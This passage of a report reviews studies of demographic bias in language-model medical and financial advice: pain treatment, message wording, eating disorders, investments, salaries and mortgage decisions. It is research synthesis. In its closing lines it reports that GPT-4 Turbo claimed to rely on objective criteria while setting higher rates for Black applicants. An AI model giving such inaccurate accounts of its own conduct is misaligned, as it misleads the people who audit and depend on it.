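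A forced choice can also exaggerate differences. If a symptom is borderline, a chatbot that must answer "yes" or "no" may change its answer when the user's name changes. If it could write freely, it might tell both users to wait two days and see a doctor if the symptom hasn't gone away.

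## Medical advice

Doctors don't treat all patients alike, and a language model that learned from medical writing and patients' stories could repeat the same patterns. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews) reviews the research on pain. In one study of emergency patients with similar pain scores, 60% of women and 67% of men received a painkiller, 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid, and the women waited longer. In another study, half of the white medical students and trainee doctors believed myths about how Black and white bodies differ, and these participants rated a Black patient's pain lower. *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)* (Xing and Gouliev, 2025) cites a finding that Black women in the United States were about three times as likely as white women to die from pregnancy-related causes in 2024.

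A model with these habits would take women and Black patients less seriously. Experiments show some signs of this for women who write to a model themselves. For Black patients, the differences are usually small and often in the direction of more care.

### When patients write their own messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether details with no medical meaning change a model's advice. They took 147 health questions from a Reddit forum and 61 cancer cases that GPT-4 had written, each including a patient's question. They left out conditions for which the patient's sex matters, such as prostate and ovarian cancer, and edited each message in nine ways meant to leave the symptoms unchanged. The "uncertain" version added hedges such as "maybe" and "kind of", and the "colorful" version added exclamations and words like "really". Other edits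 swapped or removed the patient's gender, added typos or blank spaces, or put everything in lowercase.

Four models each generated three free-text answers to every version: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a model specialized in medicine. Llama 3 8B labeled whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or referral. The researchers counted how often an edit changed the advice, how often it changed toward less care, and how often that reduction was a mistake according to clinicians. They compared all three rates with a re-run baseline.

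The table gives the results for advice to manage at home, in percentage points above that baseline.

| Edit | Advice changed | Changed toward less care | Wrongly changed toward less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

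All of these are statistically significant except the 1.0 for typos. Colorful language had the largest effect. Typos changed the advice almost as often as swapping the gender did, but didn't clearly shift it toward less care. The models also more often withdrew advice to see a clinician after a gender swap (4.1 points), colorful language (3.8) or uncertain language (2.4).

The row for swapped gender combines women rewritten as men with men rewritten as women, so without separate results it doesn't show whether women get less care than men. Lowercase letters, which have nothing to do with gender, had about the same effect. The re-run baseline may also be too lenient, since Yang and colleagues found that similar effects of gender disappeared in two Llama models when they used paraphrases as the baseline.

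#### The gap between women and men

Gourabathina and colleagues also compared the models' advice to female and male patients. After most edits, the models more often failed to recommend a needed visit to women than to men. Advice about managing at home changed more often for men, but the models more often told women who needed care to stay home. Extra blank spaces alone led to about 7% more errors for women than for men.

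To test whether guesses about gender affect the advice, the researchers removed the gender from each message and asked models to guess it. They found similar gaps between the patients a model took for women and those it took for men. The guesses could have caused these gaps, but so could differences in the two groups' complaints. If the messages that models attribute to women more often describe borderline symptoms, any edit would change the advice to those patients more often.

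The researchers then tried seven of the edits on 1,333 exam-style cases, some of them acted out as conversations between AI agents. Diagnostic accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points on average, with losses ranging from 5 to 9 points. Putting the text in capitals lowered accuracy about as much as swapping the gender. The gap between men and women mostly stayed the same. These results suggest that unusual text can easily make the models less accurate for all patients.

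#### Comparisons with medical students and physicians

A change of wording can change a doctor's advice too. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, gave 800 medical texts, including edited versions like those above, to four models and 36 medical students. Three students read each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case. The models almost never recommended managing the problem at home, while the students recommended it about 37 percentage points more often on average.

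To compare how stable the answers were, the researchers used mutual information, a measure of how much one answer reveals about another. If *a* is the answer to the original message and *b* the answer to the edited one,

MI = Σ P(*a*, *b*) × log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))]

The score is zero when the first answer does not help predict the second. The students scored significantly higher than the models, and the researchers concluded that models are more sensitive to gender and style.

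That conclusion doesn't follow, because the score also depends on how varied the answers are. A model that recommends home care for 2% of messages and never changes its answer after an edit would score 0.10, using natural logarithms. If the students recommended home care for 40% of messages and changed their answer for a fifth of all messages, equally often in each direction, they would score 0.18. The model would score lower despite being perfectly consistent, so models that nearly always give the same answer will look unstable on this measure whether or not they are.

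*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a third study from the same group, avoids this problem by measuring accuracy. It compared five models with ten physicians, and took the correct answer for each case to be the majority vote of three physicians who had read the original version. On the original versions, GPT-4o was correct 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. More colorful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5 32B's by 16. For both models, changes of tone reduced accuracy more than changes of gender.

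Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a more emotional message can make a patient sound sicker, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the edit.

| | Change in accuracy after an edit |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 points |
| MedGemma 27B | −1.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.5 points |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 points |
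| Qwen2.5 32B | −13.0 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −14.2 points |

The physicians' answers were stable partly because the researchers selected cases for that stability. The large losses for Qwen and DeepSeek are harder to dismiss. MedGemma, a medical model, was the most stable but the least accurate on the original cases.

Most of the models in this study recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and edits often made this worse. In *The Medium is the Message*, by contrast, edits pushed the advice toward less care. The evidence that wording changes medical advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that a particular style leads to too little care. The earlier paper likewise states that it aimed to show that answers change, not that a given edit reliably shifts them in one direction.

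#### When patients tell their own story

The edits above changed a few words at a time, but *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) used a Gemini model to retell 1,000 medical exam cases in full. Each case was retold in the voices of a clinician, a patient with money and work troubles, and a patient who spoke of family and tradition and described symptoms in metaphors. None of the retellings named the patient's race or gave an income figure.

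All 12 open models in the study were most accurate with the clinician's voice. Their average accuracy was 63.5% for that version, 54.6% for the patient with money troubles and 53.1% for the patient who used metaphors. Averaged over the two patient voices, accuracy was 9.6 points lower than with the clinician's voice, so the models gave 26% more wrong answers. The models had 3 billion to 24 billion parameters, and the gap was not noticeably smaller for the larger ones.

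For example, a patient with frontotemporal dementia says "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", where the clinician's version has "no hallucinations". Of 11 models, 8 chose the right diagnosis from the clinician's version, but 8 chose Lewy body dementia, a disease known for visual hallucinations, when given the patient's wording. The models seem to have treated the mention of spirits as a symptom even though the patient denied seeing them. They could make that mistake without guessing the patient's culture.

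The patients' versions were also more than twice as long as the clinician's, gave the age in figures only about half the time, and often added details such as a home remedy. Singh and colleagues tested whether each of these differences explained the gap. The gap was about the same for shorter and longer retellings. It was 8.5 points when both patient versions gave the age in figures, and 6.5 points in the 106 cases that also had almost no added medical detail. In 84 cases, the Gemini model had pasted the entire original case after the story about money troubles. The gap in those cases was still 6.8 points, so missing facts can't explain it.

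The researchers used a higher randomness setting to write the patients' versions than the clinician's, so they can't attribute the gap to voice alone. Three physicians rated the clinician's version as the most realistic and the one with metaphors as the least. Models may therefore lose less accuracy with real patients than with these characters. Telling the model to ignore how the patient spoke removed only 14% of the gap, but the gap halved when a model first rewrote the patient's story as a clinical note and then answered from the note.

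#### Eating disorders and user bios

Ordinary diet advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) took 97 questions from an online forum for people with eating disorders and placed a short bio of the user before each one. Every bio stated two of three facts: the user's race, gender, and body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. The models therefore did not have to guess the facts being tested.

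Three open models, Gemma 4 31B, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6 27B, answered the questions. Claude then graded each answer on seven kinds of harm, such as encouraging disordered behavior or helping to hide symptoms. An answer earned 2 points for low risk, 1 for medium and 0 for high in each category, so

safety score = total points / 14

Women received safer answers than men, and white users received safer answers than Black or Asian users. All three models showed these differences, but the gaps were generally under 5 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Moving one category by one risk level changes the score by about 7 points, so a 5-point gap would result if seven in ten answers for one group were one level riskier in a single category.

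Body size mattered much more. Users with a low BMI scored about 15 points higher than those with a high BMI in Gemma and GLM, and 25 points higher in Qwen. Wang and colleagues link all these gaps to the stereotype that eating disorders affect thin white women. A heavier man who is starving himself could get dieting tips where a thin woman would get a warning.

Some of the BMI gap may be justified, since it is more urgent to stop an underweight person from losing weight. The bios also gave the user's goal BMI, and a very low goal is a warning sign. Nothing similar justifies the differences by race and gender, but they are small enough that bias in the grading could matter. Claude graded the answers with the bios included, so it may have graded the same answer differently for different users. The researchers checked its grades against a clinician's only for answers without bios.

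The bias here favors women, unlike the gap in *The Medium is the Message*. The results on race also differ from those of Kearney and colleagues, whose two models tended to recommend care more often to non-white users after real conversations. A model may be more protective of a group on one medical subject and less protective on another, depending on the stereotype associated with the subject.

### When someone else describes the patient

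In another group of studies, the patient appears in a case description and the likely user is a clinician. The largest, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025), tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases. Each case came in 32 versions with identical medical details but different patient backgrounds. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations, about six for every combination of model, case and background.

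Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an announcement from the researchers' institution, says the models "occasionally" altered their decisions based on the patient's background. They more often recommended advanced tests such as CT and MRI scans for high-income patients, and no further testing for low-income patients. They also referred some groups for mental health evaluations without a medical need.

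*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients labeled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessment six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups. These patterns appeared in all nine models and remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. According to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, the recommendations didn't match what doctors would advise.

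The practical importance of the "six to seven times" figure depends on how often the models recommended an assessment to other patients. The figure would fit an increase from 1% to 6.5% or from 10% to 65%. In either case, a patient with a broken wrist who is referred to a psychiatrist because of a word in the record has good reason to object. Extra care can also do harm, particularly when it involves an invasive procedure.

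In this study, the models recommended less testing for low-income patients, which matches a familiar inequality. But they tended to escalate care for Black patients, whereas research on human doctors would lead us to expect neglect.

#### The 2026 pain audit

Young and Matthews looked for that pattern directly and did not find it. They wrote six cases of acute pain, including a kidney stone and a broken thigh bone, and took another 50 from Q-Pain, a public collection of clinician-written cases. Each patient appeared as a man and as a woman of each of four races, identified by either an explicit label or a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided on a drug. The researchers compared each patient with a white man who had the same condition.

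The first of their two studies tested four small open models on the six cases and found no significant differences after correction for multiple comparisons. The second used both sets of cases to test 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some models were tested under more than one setting, such as with extended reasoning on and off, which made 24 configurations in all. None of the 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction across the whole study. When the researchers corrected only for the comparisons within each configuration, six differences were significant. In all six, the model rated a Black patient's pain higher than the white man's or offered the Black patient an opioid more often.

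Every difference in pain ratings was equivalent to zero within a margin of one point. That margin is wide enough that a model could rate every Black patient half a point lower and still pass. But on the 50 Q-Pain cases, 237 of 238 differences were also equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point, so any average bias these models had in rating this kind of pain was slight.

The results on opioids are less conclusive. The first study couldn't exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. In the second, 229 of 238 differences in how often the models offered an opioid were equivalent to zero within 10 points, and all 238 were within a margin of about 16 points. The gap between women and men in emergency care was 11 points, so the second study rules out a gap that large in most comparisons but not all. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on these cases offered an opioid to at least 95%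 of the white men, so they could hardly have offered one more often to any other group.

Recommendations differed far more between models than between patients of different races or sexes. Gemma 3 12B recommended the high dose for 6% of white male patients, and Llama 3.2 3B for 93%. Gemma 3 also recommended it about 25 percentage points more often when the researchers used a commercial service instead of a compressed copy on their own computer. The service also used different software and a different prompt format, so they can't tell which difference caused the change. At least in cases like these, a hospital's choice of model and settings would probably affect a patient's pain treatment more than the patient's race or sex.

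Two details of the audit show how easily it could have gone wrong. In a pilot, the case descriptions included the patient's own pain score, and two of the four models copied it every time. An audit using those cases would have found no bias in those two models because they weren't assessing pain at all. Later, Gemma 3 seemed to rate white men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's, but nearly all of the difference came from Greg Baker, one of the two names used for white men. Compared with the other name, Todd Walsh, the average difference was only 0.01 points. If Greg Baker had been the only white man's name in the test, the researchers might have reported a bias against white men.

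#### Smaller studies of diagnosis and treatment

Some smaller studies find differences in particular models. Xing and Gouliev gave five models ten emergency cases, changing only the patient's race. For each case and each of four races, each model listed ten possible diagnoses ten times, and the researchers checked how highly it ranked the diagnoses that experts considered most important. They found no significant differences for GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, two for Gemini 2.5 Pro, four for Llama 3.3 and eight for Grok 3. If they compared every pair of races in every case, they ran 60 tests per model. Chance alone would then produce about three significant results for each model, so only Grok 3's total would stand out.

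*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 study of three Chinese models, found that Qwen's answers suggested lower pain medication needs for women. Young and Matthews tested several Qwen models and found no such difference. The questions differed between the two studies, and the versions of Qwen may have differed too, so neither refutes the other.

### Why the studies disagree

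The two largest studies of described patients seem to contradict each other, but they tested different things.

| | Omar and colleagues | Young and Matthews |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 emergency cases | 56 cases of pain |
| Models | 9 | 17 |
| What varied | Race, gender, income, housing, sexuality and others | Race and sex |
| Decisions | Urgency, tests, treatment, mental health evaluation | Pain rating, opioid and dose |
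| Main result | Differences in all nine models | No difference after correction |

The *Nature Medicine* study and the pain audit probably differ in large part because they tested different groups. Several of the largest differences in the *Nature Medicine* study involved income, housing and sexuality, which the pain audit left out. Young and Matthews describe another study, on emergency triage, in which homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use led models to change patients' priority in harmful ways, while race, language and insurance did not. Vohra and Ravikiran's preregistered audit also found no racial gap in triage ratings. Developers may have trained models to be especially careful about race, or models may treat a patient's housing as more medically relevant.

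The decisions also differed in how much they depended on the medical details. In the pain audit, those details accounted for 79% to 99% of the variation in ratings on the Q-Pain cases, which left little for the patient's identity to influence. The decision to add a mental health evaluation depends less on those details, and a model can recommend one for almost anybody.

Sample size also matters. A study of 1.7 million answers can detect differences too small to affect many patients, while a study of 50 cases can miss moderate ones. But sample size can't explain the whole disagreement, because a sixfold difference is large unless the starting rate was tiny.

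Newer models may be less biased in how they treat pain. Young and Matthews note that GPT-2 and GPT-3 recommended different pain treatment for different groups on the Q-Pain cases, while a later test of GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 hospital cases found no effect of race or sex. These results don't tell us much about other decisions. In an earlier triage audit by Young and Matthews, swapping the patient's gender changed the answers of five commercial models in 10% to 44% of cases. That range overstates the effect of gender because it includes changes that would have happened anyway on a re-run.

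The studies agree on race more than their headlines suggest. Omar and colleagues found that chatbots recommended more urgent care for Black patients. The few differences in the pain audit and most of Kearney and colleagues' medical results went the same way. *Safer for Whom?* is the exception, and it concerns an illness that people stereotypically associate with white women.

Case descriptions usually read like a textbook, with the symptoms in order and no apologies. If hedging, exclamations and metaphors cause most of the problem, an audit that uses such tidy descriptions will miss most of it. The pain audit also required models to answer in a fixed format with one sentence of explanation, which would hide any differences in tone or warnings.

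### How a worried message could delay treatment

In an invented example, a woman writes to a chatbot two days after flying home for nine hours in a cramped seat. She says, "It's probably nothing and I'm sure I'm being silly, but my left calf is kind of sore and maybe a bit swollen? I'm really worried!!" The chatbot reassures her that muscle soreness is common after travel and suggests stretching, putting her leg up and seeing how it feels in a few days.

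Soreness and swelling in one calf after a long flight can mean a blood clot, which can travel to the lungs. The user needed an examination that day but waited until Friday, when she became short of breath and called an ambulance. If she had written "My left calf has been sore and swollen since a nine-hour flight on Sunday", the chatbot might have told her to see a doctor at once.

We can't tell from a single conversation why the chatbot got this wrong. It may have reacted to the words "probably nothing", or inferred that she was a woman and attributed her symptoms to anxiety, as some doctors do. The answer may also have been chance. Her apology for asking isn't medically relevant, though her sex may be for some symptoms.

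We can roughly estimate how often wording like hers would matter. In *The Medium is the Message*, uncertain language led chatbots to wrongly advise managing at home about 2.3 more times per 100 messages, and colorful language about 5.9 more times. If 10,000 people wrote in one of these styles, the chatbot would wrongly advise 230 to 590 more of them to stay home. If a third of those people followed the advice, a share chosen only for illustration, about 80 to 200 would delay care they needed. The rates come from four older models and edited test messages, so the number for a current chatbot could be much lower. Most delays would do no lasting damage.

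The woman might still have avoided the delay by asking a friend, searching for her symptoms, or ignoring the chatbot and calling a doctor. The chatbot could also have told her to get help immediately if she became short of breath, or asked whether only one leg was swollen. If she had said yes, a clot would have been more likely, regardless of how worried she sounded.

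## Financial advice: saving, pay and credit

Questions about money often have no single right answer, so assumptions about who is asking can easily affect the advice. *Gender differences in financial advice*, a study of the minutes of about 27,000 advisory meetings, found that human advisers recommended funds with higher fees to women, even at the same level of risk, and gave them fewer rebates. The study links this to stereotypes about clients.

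Chatbots also give women and men different investment advice, though the gap in recent models is small. Results on pay are mixed. The largest racial gaps come from experiments in which a model assesses a loan applicant, who is not the user.

### Investment advice for nurses and web developers

In *Implicit bias in LLMs* (2024), Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav of Tel Aviv University asked GPT-4, as a 30-year-old user, where to invest $150,000. The prompts stated the user's occupation and income but not their gender, which the occupation was meant to imply. The researchers asked ChatGPT which occupations women or men dominate, then paired one of each at the same income. The pairs were preschool teacher and construction worker ($41,000), registered nurse and web developer ($76,000), and nurse practitioner and engineering manager ($110,000). GPT-4 answered each of the six prompts 400 times.

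The researchers sorted the recommendations into 12 types. Six types were significantly more common for one group of occupations:

| Recommendation | Occupations dominated by women | Occupations dominated by men |
|---|---|---|
| Starting or funding a business | 29% | 61% |
| Speculative investments, such as cryptocurrency | 21% | 49% |
| Stocks and bonds | 96% | 98% |
| Seeing a financial adviser | 58% | 37% |
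| Paying off debt | 25% | 15% |
| Insurance and health accounts | 19% | 2% |

The researchers then asked 243 people who had studied finance or accounting to rate how risky each type of advice was, from 1 to 7. The three types that GPT-4 recommended more often to the "male" occupations averaged 5.3, and the three it recommended more often to the "female" ones averaged 2.8. The raters also said whether people usually give each type of advice to achieve a gain or to avoid a loss. They chose "gain" 89% of the time for the "male" types and 46% of the time for the "female" types, so the advice to implied women was more about avoiding losses.

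The study also describes the advice to implied women as more patronizing. That difference is statistically significant, but the automated scores for patronizing language were only about 2% apart, a gap that a reader would be unlikely to notice.

Less risky advice isn't necessarily worse. GPT-4 mentioned stocks and bonds almost equally often to both groups, and most of the gap in risk came from cryptocurrency and business ventures. A nurse who never hears about cryptocurrency may have been better advised than the web developer who does. The study doesn't show that the women's version of the advice would have left them poorer.

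Occupation can also affect the advice without any guess about gender. GPT-4 might suggest health-related investments to nurses because they work in healthcare. To separate the two effects, Etgar and colleagues collected another 1,600 answers for nurses and web developers who stated that they were male or female. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Recommendation | Original gap, web developer minus nurse | Effect of stating "male" instead of "female" | Effect of being a web developer instead of a nurse |
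|---|---|---|---|
| Starting or funding a business | +34 | +14 | +17 |
| Speculative investments | +49 | +7 | +15 |
| Seeing a financial adviser | −22 | −10 | −6 |
| Insurance and health accounts | −26 | −2 | −15 |

Gender and occupation both affected GPT-4's advice, though for health accounts the effect was nearly all due to occupation. The researchers conclude that GPT-4 was responding partly to the gender an occupation implies. That is plausible, but the follow-up measured GPT-4's response to a stated gender and didn't test whether it had assumed the original nurse was a woman.

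### Retests on newer models

GPT-4 is now several generations old, but later studies still find a gap. Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a “Wo”*, gave 33 models from five developers prompts that were identical except for the word "man" or "woman". The models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less of their money into equity funds, which hold shares in many companies. The gap appeared across developers and in both older and newer models. It shrank when the prompts gave more information about the investor, but didn't disappear.

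In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on requests for spending and investing advice that 1,000 US adults wrote themselves, since real users don't write identical prompts. The model recommended putting a larger share in diversified equity funds in response to men's prompts than to women's.

To find out why, the researchers took prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added labels such as "I am a man" at random. If *E*(writer, label) is the average recommended share in equity funds, the gap has two parts:

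gap = [*E*(men, "man") − *E*(women, "man")] + [*E*(women, "man") − *E*(women, "woman")]

The first bracket compares men's and women's prompts under the same label, so it measures the effect of what they wrote. The second keeps women's prompts the same and changes the label. What people wrote accounted for about two-thirds of the gap, and the label for the other third. For individual stocks and cryptocurrency, the label had no effect. Labels stating the user's race left the recommendations essentially unchanged. The study's main results were similar for Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

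This is close to the test that the studies of PRISM conversations lacked, because the label holds the user's apparent gender fixed while the wording varies. It suggests that most of the difference in investment advice to women and men comes from their requests. The remaining third comes from an explicit label. A guess based on a name or a hobby would be less certain, so it would probably have a smaller effect.

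Choukhmane and colleagues also simulated what would happen to people who followed the advice throughout their lives. Average wealth at age 60 was about 5% higher with men's prompts than with women's. The gap was about as large between people who scored high and low on financial literacy, and between those who had and hadn't used AI for financial guidance before. People who know less about money may therefore get advice that leaves them somewhat less wealthy. By standard economic theory, most people in every group would still do better following the advice than they do now, because GPT-5.2 steered nearly everyone toward diversified funds and a savings buffer of more than $10,000 by age 30.

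### Which facts about a client matter

A good adviser considers a client's age, income, debts and plans. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) tested whether four OpenAI models do so. They invented 1,000 clients, independently varying these facts and the client's stated risk tolerance, which ranged from "conservative" to "aggressive". Each model then built a portfolio for every client from the same 20 investment products.

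The researchers fitted simpler statistical models that predicted the recommendations from the client's details, and measured how much each detail contributed. If *s*_j is the share of the predictive weight that comes from detail *j*, and the shares add up to 1, then

concentration = Σ *s*_j²

The score is 1 if a single detail decides everything and 1/*k* if *k* details matter equally. Risk tolerance had 88.2% of the weight in how much GPT-4o put into stocks. That alone contributes 0.882² ≈ 0.78, almost the total score. GPT-5.4 used more of the profile, but risk tolerance still had 55% of the weight. Requiring the models to search the web first lowered these shares only slightly, to 81% for GPT-4o and 51% for GPT-5.4.

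Ross and Lo argue that such advice can be unsuitable even when it matches what clients say they want. Someone who is comfortable with risk but has large debts and needs the money in two years can't afford a big loss. People also misjudge their tolerance for risk, and tend to overestimate it when markets are rising.

The client profiles didn't include gender or race, so the study can't show how much either would have mattered. It does suggest that a guess could do the most harm when a user doesn't mention risk tolerance, because the model then has to assume one and may assume a lower one for a woman. That would help explain why the gap Foltyn and Olsson found shrank when the models had more information, although neither study tested this directly.

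### What cautious advice can cost

Suppose a 30-year-old nurse with $150,000 won't need the money until she is 60. She could keep it in safe investments or in a broad stock fund. If we assume that the safe investments earn 2% a year after inflation and the stock fund 5%, after 30 years she would have

- $150,000 × 1.02³⁰ = $150,000 × 1.811 ≈ $272,000 in safe investments
- $150,000 × 1.05³⁰ = $150,000 × 4.322 ≈ $648,000 in the stock fund

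The difference is about $376,000 in today's money. Actual returns would vary, and the stock fund could lose much of its value along the way.

The gaps in recent experiments are far smaller than all or nothing. Suppose a chatbot tells a man to put 60% into the stock fund and a woman 58.2%, a gap of 1.8 percentage points. With the same assumed returns, and if they keep those proportions, he earns 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 2% = 3.8% a year and she earns 3.746%. After 30 years he has about $459,000 and she has about $452,000, or 1.5% less. She loses that money for no good reason, but many ordinary choices, such as picking a fund with higher fees, could easily matter more.

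As with salaries, rounding could concentrate the gap in fewer answers. In Ross and Lo's experiment without web search, at least 89% of the percentages were multiples of five. If Foltyn and Olsson's models rounded the same way, about a third of women may have got a figure 5 points lower than men did, and the rest the same figure as men.

Cautious advice does harm only if it fits the guessed group and not the user's goals. If the nurse wants to buy a house in two years, a savings account is the better choice, and a chatbot should also recommend one to a man with the same goal. If she is saving for retirement and can live with losses in the meantime, the same advice could cost her a lot. Stereotypes can also harm men, for example if a chatbot suggests cryptocurrency to a construction worker who can't afford to lose his savings.

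### Assumed incomes in India

A model given little information about a user's finances may make up the figures. Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, asked GPT-4o for financial advice for 31,734 fictional people in India. Every profile stated the person's gender, so the model didn't have to guess it. The profiles also varied in age, education, employment and either location, district or caste, but gave no amounts of money. GPT-4o had to estimate each person's current income and savings, and what both would be if the person followed its advice.

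The table covers the 1,404 profiles that included neither a district nor a caste. Amounts are in thousands of rupees.

| Estimate | Women, average | Men, average | Women, median | Men, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current monthly income | 14.2 | 16.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Monthly income after advice | 22.3 | 27.8 | 10 | 18 |
| Current savings | 22.8 | 38.6 | 3 | 5 |
| Savings after advice | 46.4 | 67.4 | 15 | 15 |

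On average, GPT-4o projected 45% more savings for men than for women, but the medians were equal. The averages depend heavily on the oldest profiles. The starting savings GPT-4o assumed were 59% higher for men than for women at age 70, but about 3% lower at 25 and 30.

The result for income is more convincing. Given the same request for help, GPT-4o assigned 25-year-old women and men nearly the same current income, but projected that the men would earn 12% more after following its advice.

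Mahajan also reports that adding the person's district reduced the gap in total resources (wealth, income and savings combined) from 47% to 8%, and takes this as a sign that the model relies less on gender when it is given a location. Age is a better explanation, because all the profiles with a district were 25 years old, and the gap among 25-year-olds without a district was only about 4%.

The written advice differed too. In examples from the dataset, GPT-4o suggested a government vocational program to a man, and training in tailoring, beauty services or handicrafts to a woman. It told a man with significant assets to consider a trust as well as a will, but mentioned only a will to a woman. One man got a plan covering up to five years, while the matching plan for a woman covered up to three.

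It is harder to tell how typical these examples are. An AI judge found bias in about 96% of the pairs, and a human review of 200 cases agreed with 97% of its assessments. But GPT-4o answered only once per profile, so there is no measure of how much its answers vary when the profile stays the same. Two answers to the same man might also have differed in the length of the plan or the type of training. The high rate may also mean that the judge over-detects bias, as OpenAI's researchers found GPT-4o did when they told it which answer had gone to which gender.

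Simple keyword counts show smaller differences. Words about loans and debt appeared in 29% of answers to women and 21% of answers to men, and words about government schemes in 36% and 31%. Words about learning and financial literacy were about equally common (74% and 72%), although, according to the study, GPT-4o steered women toward basic financial literacy. Keyword counts can't test that claim, because "learn basic numeracy" and "learn about mutual funds" both count as learning.

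Caste had a clearer effect on the topics GPT-4o raised. It mentioned government schemes in 71% of answers to people from Scheduled Castes, a group that has historically faced severe discrimination, and in 34% of answers to people in the General category. This difference may be useful if a scheme is open only to certain castes. GPT-4o also projected lower incomes for people from Scheduled Castes, which is harder to defend.

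### What salary to ask for

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) compared questions about knowledge with questions about pay, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B.

In the knowledge test, each model was told that it was, for example, female or Hispanic, and then answered 1,800 multiple-choice questions on 18 subjects. Only 5 of 720 comparisons between groups were significant, and only 2 remained so after correction for multiple comparisons. In another test, a user stated a gender, answered one of the questions and asked whether the answer was right. This test found more differences, and in all the significant ones the models accepted women's answers more often than men's, even when the answers were wrong.

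In the salary test, users stated their group and asked what starting salary to request for a job in Denver. The jobs covered five fields, including law and medicine, at junior and senior level, and the researchers collected 30 answers for each combination. Of 400 comparisons, 111 (28%) were significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The models often suggested lower salaries to women than to men, and to refugees than to expatriates.

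The 28% figure combines gender, ethnicity and migration status. Migration status made a significant difference for nearly every job in both models, while gender did so for 4 of the 10 jobs with Claude 3.5 Haiku and only 1 with GPT-4o mini. The researchers also combined the categories with the highest average salaries into one persona and those with the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher suggestions than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests.

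A user's perceived gender can sway salary advice more easily than answers to multiple-choice questions, because many salary figures are defensible, while a multiple-choice question has one correct answer that a capable model can pick whoever is asking. Models also learn from text that reflects real pay gaps, so when a user it takes to be a woman asks what salary to request, a model may drift toward what women typically earn. Few employers offer more than an applicant asks for, so a low suggestion can directly reduce the user's pay. Someone who starts $5,000 lower than a colleague and gets the same 3% raise every year earns about $57,000 less over ten years.

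The contrast between the two subjects is slightly less clear than the paper's title suggests, because the model played a woman or a man in the knowledge test, while in the salary test the user was the one described as belonging to a group. The test in which users checked their own answers is a fairer comparison, and it found a consistent difference.

Users in the salary test stated their group, which few people would do when asking about pay. Sorokovikova and colleagues argue that a chatbot with a memory may already have this information. Their concern is reasonable, but Kearney and colleagues found only small average salary gaps after real conversations.

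### Loan applicants described to a model

The best-known experiment on credit had a model assess loan applicants, as a bank might, rather than advise users. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022. They made six versions of each, labeling the applicant Black or white and assigning a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo to recommend whether to approve the loan and what interest rate to charge.

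The model recommended loan approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with identical applications, and it recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. The effect on approval was about twice that of lowering the credit score by 61 points. Gaps also appeared when the researchers removed the race label and signaled race through the applicant's name or city. Hispanic applicants also got worse recommendations than white applicants, but the gap was smaller. There was no strong evidence of a difference between women and men.

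The gaps were largest for applicants with weaker finances. At a credit score of 654, the researchers estimate a gap of 13.3 percentage points in approval rates and 0.47 percentage points in interest rates. On an average loan of $334,000 over 30 years, a Black borrower would be charged 5.88% and a white borrower 5.41%. The Black borrower would pay about $99 more a month, or $35,700 in total.

A lender couldn't justify the model's higher interest rates for Black borrowers as a better estimate of risk. In a separate set of real loans, Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments at similar rates. Once the researchers accounted for credit risk, the two groups got similar interest rates from real lenders, and also from the model when it wasn't given the borrower's race. The model set higher rates for Black borrowers only when race was included.

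Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" in each decision eliminated the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 points, so the model could assess the applications more evenly than it did by default. Asking the model about its own fairness would not have revealed these gaps, because when the researchers asked whether it would discriminate between loan applicants, it replied that it relied on objective criteria.

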